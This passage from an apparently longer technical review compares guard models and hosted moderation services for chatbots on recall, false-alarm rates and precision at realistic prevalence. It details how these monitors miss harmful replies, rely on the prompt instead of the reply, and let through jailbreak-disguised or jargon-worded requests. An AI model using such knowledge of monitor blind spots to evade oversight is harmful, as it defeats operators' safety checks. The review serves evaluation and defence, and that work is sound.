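The way Harsh and colleagues ran some models may also have lowered their recall. GuardReasoner normally writes out its reasoning before giving a label, but they asked the 3B version for a single word, and its recall was 51%. In a different test, where the same version could reason first, its recall on prompts was 90%. Harsh and colleagues also wrote the policies that gpt-oss-safeguard applied, one for each category, and those policies could have caused its low recall.

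### Recall on prompts and on replies

That test is from *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a new guard model. The team had an interest in how its own model scored, but little in how the others ranked. *REALGUARD* used six sets of prompts and five sets of replies, and reported recall for both.

| Guard model | Recall on prompts | Recall on replies | Miss rate on replies |
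|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.4% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 63.6% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 90.5% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 89.6% | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 94.6% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 78.3% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 83.6% | 86.3% | 13.7% |

All but one of these guards caught a smaller share of the harmful replies than of the harmful prompts. WildGuard, for example, missed 9.5% of the harmful prompts but 27.7% of the harmful replies. The exception, Roblox Guard, built by the game platform, had the best recall on replies but probably also raised more false alarms. Liu and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If about 45% of the replies are harmful, as the usual make-up of these datasets suggests, Roblox Guard flags around 20% of the harmless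 replies, Qwen3Guard in strict mode 15% and Llama Guard 4 about 5%.

Llama Guard 4's 52.5% is well below the 69% that Meta reports for English replies, but well above the 33.3% that Harsh and colleagues measured on prompts. The Qwen3Guard model is the one Harsh and colleagues call Qwen Guard. Liu and colleagues measured higher recall on prompts for it than Harsh and colleagues did, by 11 points in strict mode and 32 points in loose mode.

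The prompt and reply columns come mostly from different datasets, so the gap between them may partly reflect the data. WildGuardTest allows a closer comparison because it labels the prompt and the reply of a conversation separately, though only F1 is available for each. Liu and colleagues report that F1 falls from 88.0% on prompts to 75.6% on replies for WildGuard, and from 74.1% to 66.7% for Llama Guard 4. These falls don't prove that the guards miss a larger share of harmful replies than of harmful prompts, because only about 17% of the replies are harmful, which lowers F1 even if both error rates stay the same.

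BeaverTails gives a contrary example. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 36% of the harmful prompts that Harsh and colleagues took from it. For BeaverTails replies, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists the model's F1 as 83.8%, a figure collected from earlier papers, which requires a recall of at least 72%. The two tests used different text and probably different policies, so a chatbot operator who wrote a third policy couldn't rely on either figure.

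### Older and newer tests that report only F1

GuardBench (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) was the first large comparison of guard models. It used 40 datasets, including new sets of prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. A general-purpose language model of similar size, with no extra training, did about as well as the specialised guards. A product sold as a guard therefore does not necessarily detect harm better than an ordinary model with suitable instructions.

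GuardBench's leaderboard is now mostly of historical interest because its 15 entries stop at Llama Guard 3 and version 3.2 of IBM's Granite Guardian. It doesn't include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B leads with an average F1 of 86.4%. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* presents that result as independent confirmation of the company's own tests. That is fair for the ranking, but a model with an F1 of 86.4% could have a miss rate of up to 24%.

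All 15 models on the leaderboard have a lower F1 on English replies than on English prompts. The drop is small for some, such as MD-Judge (86.1% to 85.9%), and large for others, such as the 9B version of ShieldGemma (77.4% to 61.3%).

Recent papers mostly reuse the same five sets of replies, so their results are easy to compare. The table shows F1 with the lowest possible recall in brackets. Liu and colleagues measured the results in the first three rows, and the last row comes from figures that Lenin and colleagues collected.

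| Guard model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 81.9% (69%) | 43.7% (28%) | 69.8% (54%) | 89.0% (80%) | 66.7% (50%) |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.0% (75%) | 64.1% (47%) | 84.1% (73%) | 94.7% (90%) | 75.6% (61%) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 86.7% (76%) | 69.9% (54%) | 86.6% (76%) | 91.6% (84%) | 79.9% (67%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 88.2% (79%) | 63.8% (47%) | 83.8% (72%) | 93.8% (88%) | 80.7% (68%) |

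In one cell, the F1 also sets a useful upper limit on recall. A guard can't raise more false alarms than there are harmless replies, so if a share s of the replies is harmful,

highest possible recall = F1 / (s × (2 − F1))

whenever that comes to less than 1. About 55% of SafeRLHF's test replies are harmful. With an F1 of 43.7%, Llama Guard 4's recall on them can be no higher than about 51%, and it would reach that only by flagging every harmless reply as well. At a more plausible false-alarm rate of 10%, its recall would be about 30%. Llama Guard 4 therefore misses at least half of the harmful replies in SafeRLHF, and probably more than two thirds.

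Different teams mostly get similar F1 scores when they test the same model on the same replies. Llama Guard 3's F1 on BeaverTails is 67.9% in the Qwen team's report, 67.7% in Liu and colleagues' test, and 67.8% in *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Such agreement can't be assumed, though, because results for ShieldGemma 2B on HarmBench's prompts differ widely. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 11.8%, which converts to a recall of about 6%, while Harsh and colleagues measured a recall of 82% on the 103 prompts they kept. The two teams used different selections of prompts, but a gap that wide suggests that they also gave the model different instructions or thresholds.

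Results in other languages and on images are worse. Lenin and colleagues quote an F1 of 53.4% for Llama Guard 4 and 77.6% for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages in which about 17% of the replies are harmful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.48% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's older image guard, on a set of harmful images, which means it caught almost none of them.

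### A guard can score well without reading the reply

Lenin and colleagues report miss and false-alarm rates for each dataset, but only for their own guard, HaloGuard 2.0. With the same threshold rule for every dataset, it misses 6% of the harmful replies in XSTest, 7% in HarmBench, 19% in BeaverTails, 21% in SafeRLHF and 30% in WildGuardTest. Its false-alarm rate ranges from 0% on HarmBench to 27% on Aegis 2.0. Over all six datasets, it misses about 19% of the harmful replies and flags 14% of the harmless ones. These figures come from the guard's developers, who chose the threshold rule on the same benchmarks, although the average F1 was only 0.3 points lower in a check on held-out halves.

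More worryingly, an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 usually failed to tell a harmful reply from a safe one. The team wrote 332 pairs of replies to test this. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one was safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. The team concluded that the guard was judging the prompt and largely ignoring what the chatbot wrote.

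The fault came from the training data, where nearly 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first word, so the guard could learn to predict the label from the prompt. Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal this. The early version's average F1 on the six sets of replies was 72.8%, higher than the 68.9% that Lenin and colleagues quote for Llama Guard 4. Extra training on matched replies raised the average to 83.6%. The team ran the test of pairs only on its own models, so the results don't show whether Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard also relies on the prompt.

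In the FMEA example, the request for self-harm instructions is phrased as fiction, so the prompt may look harmless. A guard that relies mostly on the prompt would tend to miss this failure, even if it had good recall on a public set of replies. To claim a detection credit for that row, the analyst would need a test in which harmless-looking prompts lead to harmful replies about self-harm. Liu and colleagues report overall recall for replies and F1 by dataset, but no recall for self-harm replies.

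## How much do the hosted moderation services miss?

OpenAI's older moderation model missed about 95% of the harmful requests in one public test set, and Azure AI Content Safety missed about 97%. Both services do much better on hateful, sexual or violent text. OpenAI's current model, omni-moderation, missed about 26% of the harmful prompts in a 2026 test. These rates differ mostly because the tests count different things as harmful and used different versions of the services. An analyst needs to know both the test's definition of harm and the version tested before using a published miss rate.

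### Two services on thirteen tests

Choi and colleagues tested both services on eight public datasets and on their own ExpGuardTest, which has 2,275 prompts about finance, medicine and law, 1,188 of them with replies. They report only F1. The last column below shows the guard model WildGuard for comparison. WildGuard probably has an advantage on WildGuardTest, because the same developers created both.

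| Test set | Content judged | OpenAI F1 | Azure AI Content Safety F1 | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | Prompts | 79.0% | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| XSTest | Prompts | 57.6% | 67.1% | 94.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts | 36.2% | 46.3% | 80.8% |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 25.4% | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 12.1% | 31.7% | 88.7% |
| HarmBench | Prompts | 9.6% | 5.3% | 98.7% |
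| ExpGuardTest | Prompts | 0.5% | 14.1% | 84.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Replies | 84.1% | 37.1% | 83.5% |
| WildGuardTest | Replies | 37.1% | 26.6% | 75.8% |
| HarmBench | Replies | 20.6% | 35.2% | 86.3% |
| BeaverTails | Replies | 15.7% | 34.7% | 84.1% |
| SafeRLHF | Replies | 9.7% | 20.1% | 64.2% |
| ExpGuardTest | Replies | 0.6% | 2.6% | 77.4% |

Choi and colleagues tested classifiers on 239 HarmBench requests, all of them harmful. OpenAI's service caught 12 and Azure's caught six or seven, while WildGuard caught 233.

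For an output guard, the SafeRLHF replies are more relevant. The team sampled 1,000 prompts that each had a safe and an unsafe reply, so half the replies were harmful, which narrows the range of possible recalls. OpenAI's service caught between 5% and 10% of the harmful replies, and Azure's caught between 11% and 22%. The true recalls are probably near the bottom of these ranges, because to reach the top a service would again have to flag every harmless reply.

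OpenAI's moderation service has a recall close to zero on the finance, medical and legal prompts. About 54% of these prompts in the full dataset are harmful. If the test set has the same share, it contains roughly 1,230 harmful prompts, and OpenAI's F1 scores (0.0% for finance, 1.0% for medicine and 0.7% for law) are consistent with the service catching three of them in total. Azure's service must have caught between 8% and 14% of the harmful prompts.

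Choi and colleagues designed these prompts to be hard to spot. They used GPT-4o to write the harmful ones and, for the shorter prompts, instructed it to use technical terms instead of openly harmful keywords. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misrepresentation, but its wording is not abusive.

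Some of the labels, which three language models assigned by majority vote, are also debatable. In one published example, two of the three models labelled a question about how to perform Durkan's test, a routine check for carpal tunnel syndrome, as unqualified professional advice. Letting such a question through counts as a miss but does hardly any harm. Authors with banking experience checked the finance labels and mostly agreed with the models, but no medical or legal experts checked the rest. Doubtful labels can't be the main reason for OpenAI's low score, though, because its F1 was lowest on finance, where the labels are most reliable.

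Narrow coverage seems to explain the hosted services' misses better than hosting does. ShieldGemma, which users run on their own machines, has an F1 of 17.3% on the same prompts, compared with 71.1% for Llama Guard 3. Google advertises four policy categories for ShieldGemma, the same number as Azure's service has.

The ranking reverses on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, where Azure's F1 of 80.6% is the highest of any classifier Choi and colleagues tested, OpenAI's is slightly lower, and WildGuard's is well behind. These scores are possible only if recall is at least 68% for Azure's service and 65% for OpenAI's. The set's 1,680 prompts are labeled for sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, and for narrower subcategories of some of these. OpenAI trained its own model to flag these same categories.

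### Which OpenAI model did the testers call?

Choi and colleagues published their results in 2026 but don't state which OpenAI model they called. Their scores on the public datasets suggest it was probably the model that preceded omni-moderation. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the guard model, reported results for OpenAI's service in June 2024, and OpenAI launched omni-moderation that September. The two papers give identical OpenAI scores, to the decimal, for prompts from ToxicChat, HarmBench, WildGuardTest and OpenAI's own set, and for replies from BeaverTails and HarmBench. A new model would be very unlikely to reproduce all six scores.

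It is less clear which OpenAI model was tested on the specialist prompts, which didn't exist in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that labelled them, came out in 2025, so Choi and colleagues must have called OpenAI's service after omni-moderation was available. Either omni-moderation or the older text model could have produced the near-zero result.

Two of OpenAI's scores for replies look doubtful. Choi and colleagues report an F1 of 37.1% on WildGuardTest replies, but *WildGuard* reports 16.9%. Choi and colleagues also report 84.1% on Aegis 2.0 replies, more than twice OpenAI's score on any other set of replies. These two results put OpenAI ahead of Azure, 33.4% to 30.7%, in their average for replies in public datasets. On the other three datasets, Azure averages 30.0% and OpenAI averages 15.3%.

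The older OpenAI model also did badly on undisguised requests. On WildGuardTest, its F1 was 16.3% on plain prompts and 6.8% on adversarial ones, which disguise the request. It did better on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 unsafe prompts on subjects such as self-harm, violence and child abuse. Its F1 of 63.0% there means it caught 46 of the 100.

### Omni-moderation in newer tests

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including omni-moderation. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guards. Their prompt set has 100 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless prompts. Omni-moderation's recall averaged about 74% and ranged from 38% to 95% depending on the kind of harm. These results appear to be for prompts, because they cover all 11 kinds of harm and the study's set of replies leaves out hate speech. With 100 prompts per kind of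 harm, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest recall is roughly 29% to 48%.

Omni-moderation's miss rate of about 26% is far lower than the older model's 95% on HarmBench, although the two tests used different prompts. Part of the improvement probably comes from wider coverage. OpenAI's developer guide lists categories for advice on illicit acts that apply only to omni-moderation, so the new model is at least meant to flag requests that the old one had no category for.

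The prompts were also easier. Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful or clearly harmless items, and they took some of the harmful ones from existing datasets, including OpenAI's 2022 set. In strict mode, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, the 4B version in the same mode flagged 46% of the harmless prompts. The difference in model size is unlikely to explain that gap, so omni-moderation's 74% catch rate probably reflects performance on clear-cut cases. Even on those cases, omni-moderation missed about five times as many harmful prompts as the 8B Qwen3Guard.

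A hosted general-purpose language model can do better than this. Waibl and colleagues used GPT-5.2, hosted by OpenAI, to judge whether replies were harmful. It caught 95.4% of the harmful replies and flagged none of the harmless ones, taking 1.1 seconds per reply on average. Language models wrote all the replies, and the team checked only 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones by hand, so GPT-5.2 may do worse on a real chatbot's output.

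Artificial Analysis also included omni-moderation in its comparison, which used 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. Its headline average gives the three datasets equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts for about as much as 11 ToxicChat prompts. Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy that named fraud, malware and weapons, while omni-moderation applied OpenAI's fixed categories. This is a fair comparison of products because customers can't give omni-moderation a policy, but a difference in F1 could come from the policy as much as from the model.

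### Misses and false alarms on hate speech

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both miss and false-alarm rates for hosted services on hate speech. They sent over five million queries to services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon and to Perspective API between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released omni-moderation. The Microsoft service they tested was Azure Content Moderator, which is older than Azure AI Content Safety, so its results can't be used for the newer service.

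The team used four datasets. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain mostly implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. One ToxiGen sentence links a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain more explicit language.

| Dataset | Type of hate speech | OpenAI miss rate | OpenAI false-alarm rate | Azure Content Moderator miss rate | Azure Content Moderator false-alarm rate |
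|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | about 54% (corrected) | 5.6% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| SBIC | Implicit, written by people | 53.4% | 9.0% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Civil Comments | Explicit, longer texts | 25.6% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short texts | 8.9% | 41.1% | 10.3% | 61.2% |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, which doesn't fit the paper's other results for that service. Half of the ToxiGen items are hateful, so a miss rate of 33.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of 80.6%. The paper reports 70.3%, which requires a miss rate of about 54%. The reported F1 score also fits a 54% miss rate if the score is an average over the hateful and harmless classes. The other four services' ToxiGen results are consistent, so the error is probably only in this number.

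(The paper also describes all four datasets as balanced, but the HateXplain results imply that about 59% of its items are hateful. This affects accuracy but not the two error rates.)

Both services miss more implicit hate than explicit hate. OpenAI's service also raises more false alarms on the explicit datasets than on the implicit ones, and Microsoft's does so on HateXplain but not on Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often rely on words for group identity, such as "black", to predict hate speech. This helps explain why they miss implicit hate, which may contain none of these words, and why they flag posts that reclaim a slur or argue against a racist comment, which may contain several. A chatbot's harmless answer about antisemitism or gay rights may therefore be more likely to raise a false alarm than an answer that doesn't mention such groups.

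Miss rates also depend on the cut-off. Hartmann and colleagues report the ROC-AUC, or AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off and is 50% for random guessing. OpenAI's AUC was 87.2% on ToxiGen and 87.3% on HateXplain, so its model separated hateful from harmless text about equally well on both. Yet it missed 54% of the hate in ToxiGen and 9% in HateXplain, with false-alarm rates of 6% and 41% respectively. The model evidently gives lower scores to implicit text, whether hateful or harmless, so a cut-off that suits one dataset is wrong for the other. An operator could catch more implicit hate by lowering the cut-off, but would then flag even more harmless text like that in HateXplain.

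A new cut-off would help Microsoft's older service less, because its AUC was only 67.0% on ToxiGen and 66.5% on HateXplain. For ToxiGen text about LGBTQIA+ people, the service scored 49%, no better than guessing, on a version of the AUC that mixes the group's items with a general sample. OpenAI's service scored 86% on the same measure.

The other hosted services can differ widely on the same text. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful items and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, while Google's service missed 35.5% and flagged 39.1%. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful. Amazon's service had the best balance on any dataset, with a miss rate of 8.1% and a false-alarm rate of 7.5% on Civil Comments.

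These rates may be better than an operator would see on ordinary text. For ToxiGen and Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues used only items on which all annotators agreed, which removes many of the hardest cases.

### Filters built into chatbot platforms

Cloud platforms that host language models also offer their own filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters of three unnamed platforms. Unit 42 is a research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The team finished testing before 10 March 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting. The counts below are for the filters that check prompts.

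| Platform | Harmful prompts blocked, of 123 | Miss rate | Harmless prompts flagged, of 1,000 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 47% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 112 | 9% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 114 | 7% | 131 | 13.1% |

Platform 3 blocked two more harmful prompts than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but it also flagged 125 more harmless ones. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were on mathematics questions. All three filters were on their strictest setting, so the name of a setting doesn't predict how a filter behaves.

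The miss rates don't apply to ordinary harmful requests. Unit 42 chose 123 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a request in a story or other disguise, and all of them had previously succeeded against a language model. It also switched on the platforms' filters for such attacks, so a block could mean that the filter recognised the disguise rather than the harm. For example, Waibl and colleagues found that Lakera Guard, which detects jailbreaks and similar attacks, caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreak prompts but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in the same kinds of disguise. A filter like that could do well in Unit 42's test and still miss a harmful question asked directly.

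### Abusive text and requests for harmful help

OpenAI's older model performed much like a toxicity filter. Choi and colleagues also tested Perspective API and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and both had an F1 of around 70% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set. On HarmBench, Perspective caught 12 of the 239 requests, as many as OpenAI's service, and Detoxify caught six. On the specialist prompts, all three had an F1 of 0.5% or less.

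This makes sense because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, companies sell moderation services to social media platforms and other websites where users post their own text. A moderator of such a site mainly wants to find posts that would hurt or offend readers, and hateful or sexually explicit wording is good evidence that a post would do so.

A chatbot operator has to worry about both abusive text and answers that help users do harm. Suppose a user politely asks how to split a large sum into small deposits so that a bank's monitoring won't catch it. A list of steps would help the user launder money without containing any insult or threat. A classifier for detecting abuse is unlikely to flag either the question or the answer.

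The relevant miss rate therefore depends on the failure mode. For a chatbot that insults its users or writes sexual content, the results on OpenAI's 2022 set are reasonable evidence, and they suggest that both services catch at least two thirds of such text. For a chatbot that helps with fraud, the HarmBench and specialist results are more relevant, and they give almost no support for relying on Azure's service or OpenAI's older model. Omni-moderation may be much better at detecting this, but its 74% recall is an average over too many kinds of harm to show whether it is.

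The self-harm row in the FMEA example has features of both. Self-harm is a category in OpenAI's and Azure's taxonomies, but the reply in that row gives instructions, which may read more like advice than abuse. The closest measurement comes from the 2023 test by Inan and colleagues, in which Azure's service caught 83% of self-harm replies. The test included only about 24 such replies, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 93%.

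## How many alarms are false when harmful content is rare?

If 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, about 94% of the alarms from a guard with Llama Guard 4's published error rates will be false. That percentage depends on both the guard's error rates and how common harmful replies are. Most benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful items than ordinary conversations do.

### Alarms per million replies

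Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on English replies. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies and 1% of them are harmful. At these rates, Llama Guard 4 would flag 6,900 of the 10,000 harmful replies and 108,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only 6.0% of its alarms would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping recall at 69%.

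| Prevalence | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Harmful replies missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 345,000 | 55,000 | 155,000 | 86.3% |
| 1% | 11% | 6,900 | 108,900 | 3,100 | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 690 | 109,890 | 310 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 6,900 | 990 | 3,100 | 87.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 690 | 999 | 310 | 40.9% |

A short formula gives the same results:

correct alarms / false alarms = (harmful items / harmless items) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

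Llama Guard 4's ratio of recall to false-alarm rate is 0.69 / 0.11, or about 6.3, so most of its alarms are correct only if more than about 14% of the replies are harmful. Better recall would barely help, because at 1% prevalence even a guard that caught every harmful reply would have a precision of only 8.4% if it still flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

The true prevalence in chatbot traffic is uncertain. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, a classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages as toxic, compared with 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.1% in WildChat, two older collections. These figures include the classifier's false alarms and leave out its misses. Rates are generally lower for chatbots' replies, so 1% is a reasonable assumption for an output guard.

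### What balanced test sets hide

In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of the prompts were harmful and Llama Guard 4's precision was 78.5%. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 3%, meaning about 97% of its alarms would be false.

F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), an evaluation of detectors for attacks on chatbots, used a dataset with about 11 malicious prompts for every harmless one. A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 95.6% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

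Accuracy is misleading when harmful items are rare. Only 3.7% of the prompt-and-reply pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) are harmful, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 96.3% accurate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) warns that ROC-AUC can also look too good. ROC-AUC averages over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but an operator with little harmful traffic could tolerate only the lowest of them.

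Balanced data can affect a guard's training as well as its test score. *TWGuard* (2026) trained a guard for Taiwan on data with its natural share of unsafe items, 7.2%, and compared it with a version trained on balanced data. The guard trained on the natural share raised fewer false alarms but had slightly lower recall.

### ToxicChat: real prompts, 7% toxic

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to real traffic than most public test sets. It contains 10,166 prompts that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. Perspective API first screened out many prompts that were very unlikely to be toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest. They judged 7.1% of the whole set toxic. The set is a limited model of today's traffic because it contains only opening prompts, nearly all in English, from two weeks in 2023.

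In the first results, OpenAI's service at the time missed most toxic prompts, with a recall of 11.7% and a precision of 84.3%. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, raised mostly false alarms, with a recall of 77.3% and a precision of 6.3%. At 7.1% prevalence, these figures imply that HateBERT flagged about 88% of the harmless prompts, compared with 77.3% of the toxic ones.

In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) measured how much recall a guard loses when its threshold is set for fewer false alarms. They tested the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat's 362 toxic and 4,721 harmless test prompts. The last two columns below show what the same error rates would give if harmful prompts were rarer.

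| False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision on ToxicChat | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 41% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 79% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 80% | 35% | 5.0% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% hardly improves precision, because recall falls almost as fast. The 87.5% precision in the earlier table was therefore far too optimistic for this guard, since it assumed a recall of 69% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The bottom row is only a rough estimate, though, because 0.1% of the harmless prompts is just four or five prompts.

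Lowering the false-alarm rate reduces recall less when the harmful text is blatant. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, OpenAI's service caught 63.7% of the toxic prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but 6.1% of those from ToxicChat. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to ToxicChat's more ambiguous prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that a guard set to a 1% false-alarm rate caught 24% of the harmful requests that a chatbot had answered.

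Newer guards don't always do better on ToxicChat. The first Llama Guard's results at a false-alarm rate of 1% give an F1 of about 61%, while *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports 50.9% for Llama Guard 4 and 83.1% for the 4B version of Qwen3Guard. F1 treats precision and recall alike, so the formula for the lowest possible recall, F1 / (2 − F1), also gives the lowest possible precision. The minimum precision is therefore 71% for Qwen3Guard and 34% for Llama Guard 4. If the same error rates held at 1% prevalence, at least 24% of Qwen3Guard's alarms would be correct.

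However, Qwen3Guard's score is for whichever of its two modes did better. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard model from Alibaba, reports that the 8B version of Qwen3Guard has an F1 of only 63.6% on ToxicChat in strict mode.

### Harmless text that looks harmful

A guard tends to raise false alarms on particular kinds of text, and some test sets concentrate on these. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, most of them small edits of the safe ones, such as a question about killing a person. A system that accepted everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

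*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and an F1 of 95.6% on XSTest for Arbiter, a research guard. So it flagged 12 of the safe prompts and missed about six of the unsafe ones. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is roughly 3% to 8%.

*PGuard* compares the false-alarm rates of four other guards on XSTest, OR-Bench and Alpaca. OR-Bench is a newer and larger collection of harmless prompts that seem toxic, and Alpaca is a set of ordinary instructions.

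| Guard model | XSTest prompts | XSTest replies | OR-Bench prompts | Alpaca prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 12.9% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 1.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 3.8% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

(The XSTest prompt rates don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 250, so the test must have used a different version of the set, and Arbiter's result isn't directly comparable.)

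WildGuard has the lowest false-alarm rate on XSTest prompts but one of the highest on OR-Bench, so a good result on one set of misleading prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Output guards also need their own test, since PolyGuard flagged few of the harmless XSTest prompts but more than a fifth of the harmless replies.

False-alarm rates can be far higher on the most difficult prompts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared guards on the hardest thousand prompts from OR-Bench and on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They work for Exstill, a chip company, and one of the guards they compared is the company's own Polyglot-DC2.

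| Guard model | False alarms on PHTest | False alarms on hardest OR-Bench prompts | Average F1 on English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard 4B | 9.8% | 7.2% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 17.8% | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 23.8% | 82.2% | 89.9% |

Harsh and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard had the lowest false-alarm rate of any guard they tested, 7%, but here it flagged nine in ten of the hardest prompts. Some of those prompts may not be as harmless as they were labeled. The policy that the testers wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard could also have affected the result.

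A very low false-alarm rate can mean that a service flags very little. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested hosted services for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product. The F1 scores on PHTest imply that OpenAI's service flagged about 19% of the prompts, Amazon's about 12% and Azure AI Content Safety none. But Azure's score on SAGE, Enkrypt AI's set of harmful prompts, implies it caught only about 0.5% of them.

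Ordinary users seldom write misleading prompts, so the rates on those prompts should not go directly into the prevalence formula. An operator could instead estimate a blended rate. If 1% of harmless prompts resembled XSTest and the rest resembled Alpaca, the 8B Qwen3Guard would flag 0.01 × 12.9% + 0.99 × 0.4%, or about 0.5%. If half the harmless prompts to a mental health service resembled XSTest, the rate would be nearly 7%.

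### Harmless text about identity groups

False alarms can also be more common in text about some groups of people. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) audited Perspective API, Llama Guard, services from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. The audit used about 568,000 texts, including online comments and summaries of films and television episodes, tagged for nine identity groups. For the services that return a flag, it divided each group's false-alarm rate by the service's overall rate.

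On the newer datasets, which consist mostly of film and television summaries, OpenAI's false-alarm rate was 3% overall and roughly 15% for text about men. Claude's was 8% overall and 25% for text about men. Llama Guard's worst result was for text about non-Christian religions, where its rate was about 14%, or 2.35 times its overall rate of 6%. Across the whole audit, false-alarm rates were most consistently raised for text about non-Christian religions and mostly not raised for text about straight people.

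The labels explain some of these alarms. The team counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or milder, and such films can include shootings. Of 50 false alarms the team sampled from OpenAI's results on these datasets, 29 involved violence. A service with a stricter policy on violence than the film ratings could reasonably flag them.

A test with fixed phrases avoids that difficulty because only the identity word changes. On those phrases, OpenAI's false-alarm rate for LGBT terms was 3.6 times its overall rate, while the rate for terms about men, women, race or disability was close to zero, so the identity word itself must have triggered the false alarms.

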